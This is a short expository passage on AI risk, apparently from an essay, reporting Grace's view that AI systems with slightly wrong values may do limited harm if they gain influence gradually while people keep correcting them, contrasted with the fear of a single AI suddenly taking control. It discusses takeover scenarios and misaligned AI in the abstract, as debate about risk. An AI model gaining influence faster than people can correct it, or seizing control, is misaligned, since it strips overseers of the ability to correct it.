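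The image experiments also can't show how much harm a bad maximum would do. A generator that draws one monstrous face in a million does almost no harm, and its developers can correct it. Grace thought that AI systems with slightly wrong values might also do little harm if they gained influence gradually, because people could keep changing them. She compared them with corporations and political processes, which already pursue aims that differ from most people's while laws and social pressure restrain them. In her view, the outcome depends on whether people can correct such systems faster than the systems gain influence. Someone who expects a single AI to take control suddenly will therefore find the same strange picture much more alarming than someone who expects people to have years to make corrections.
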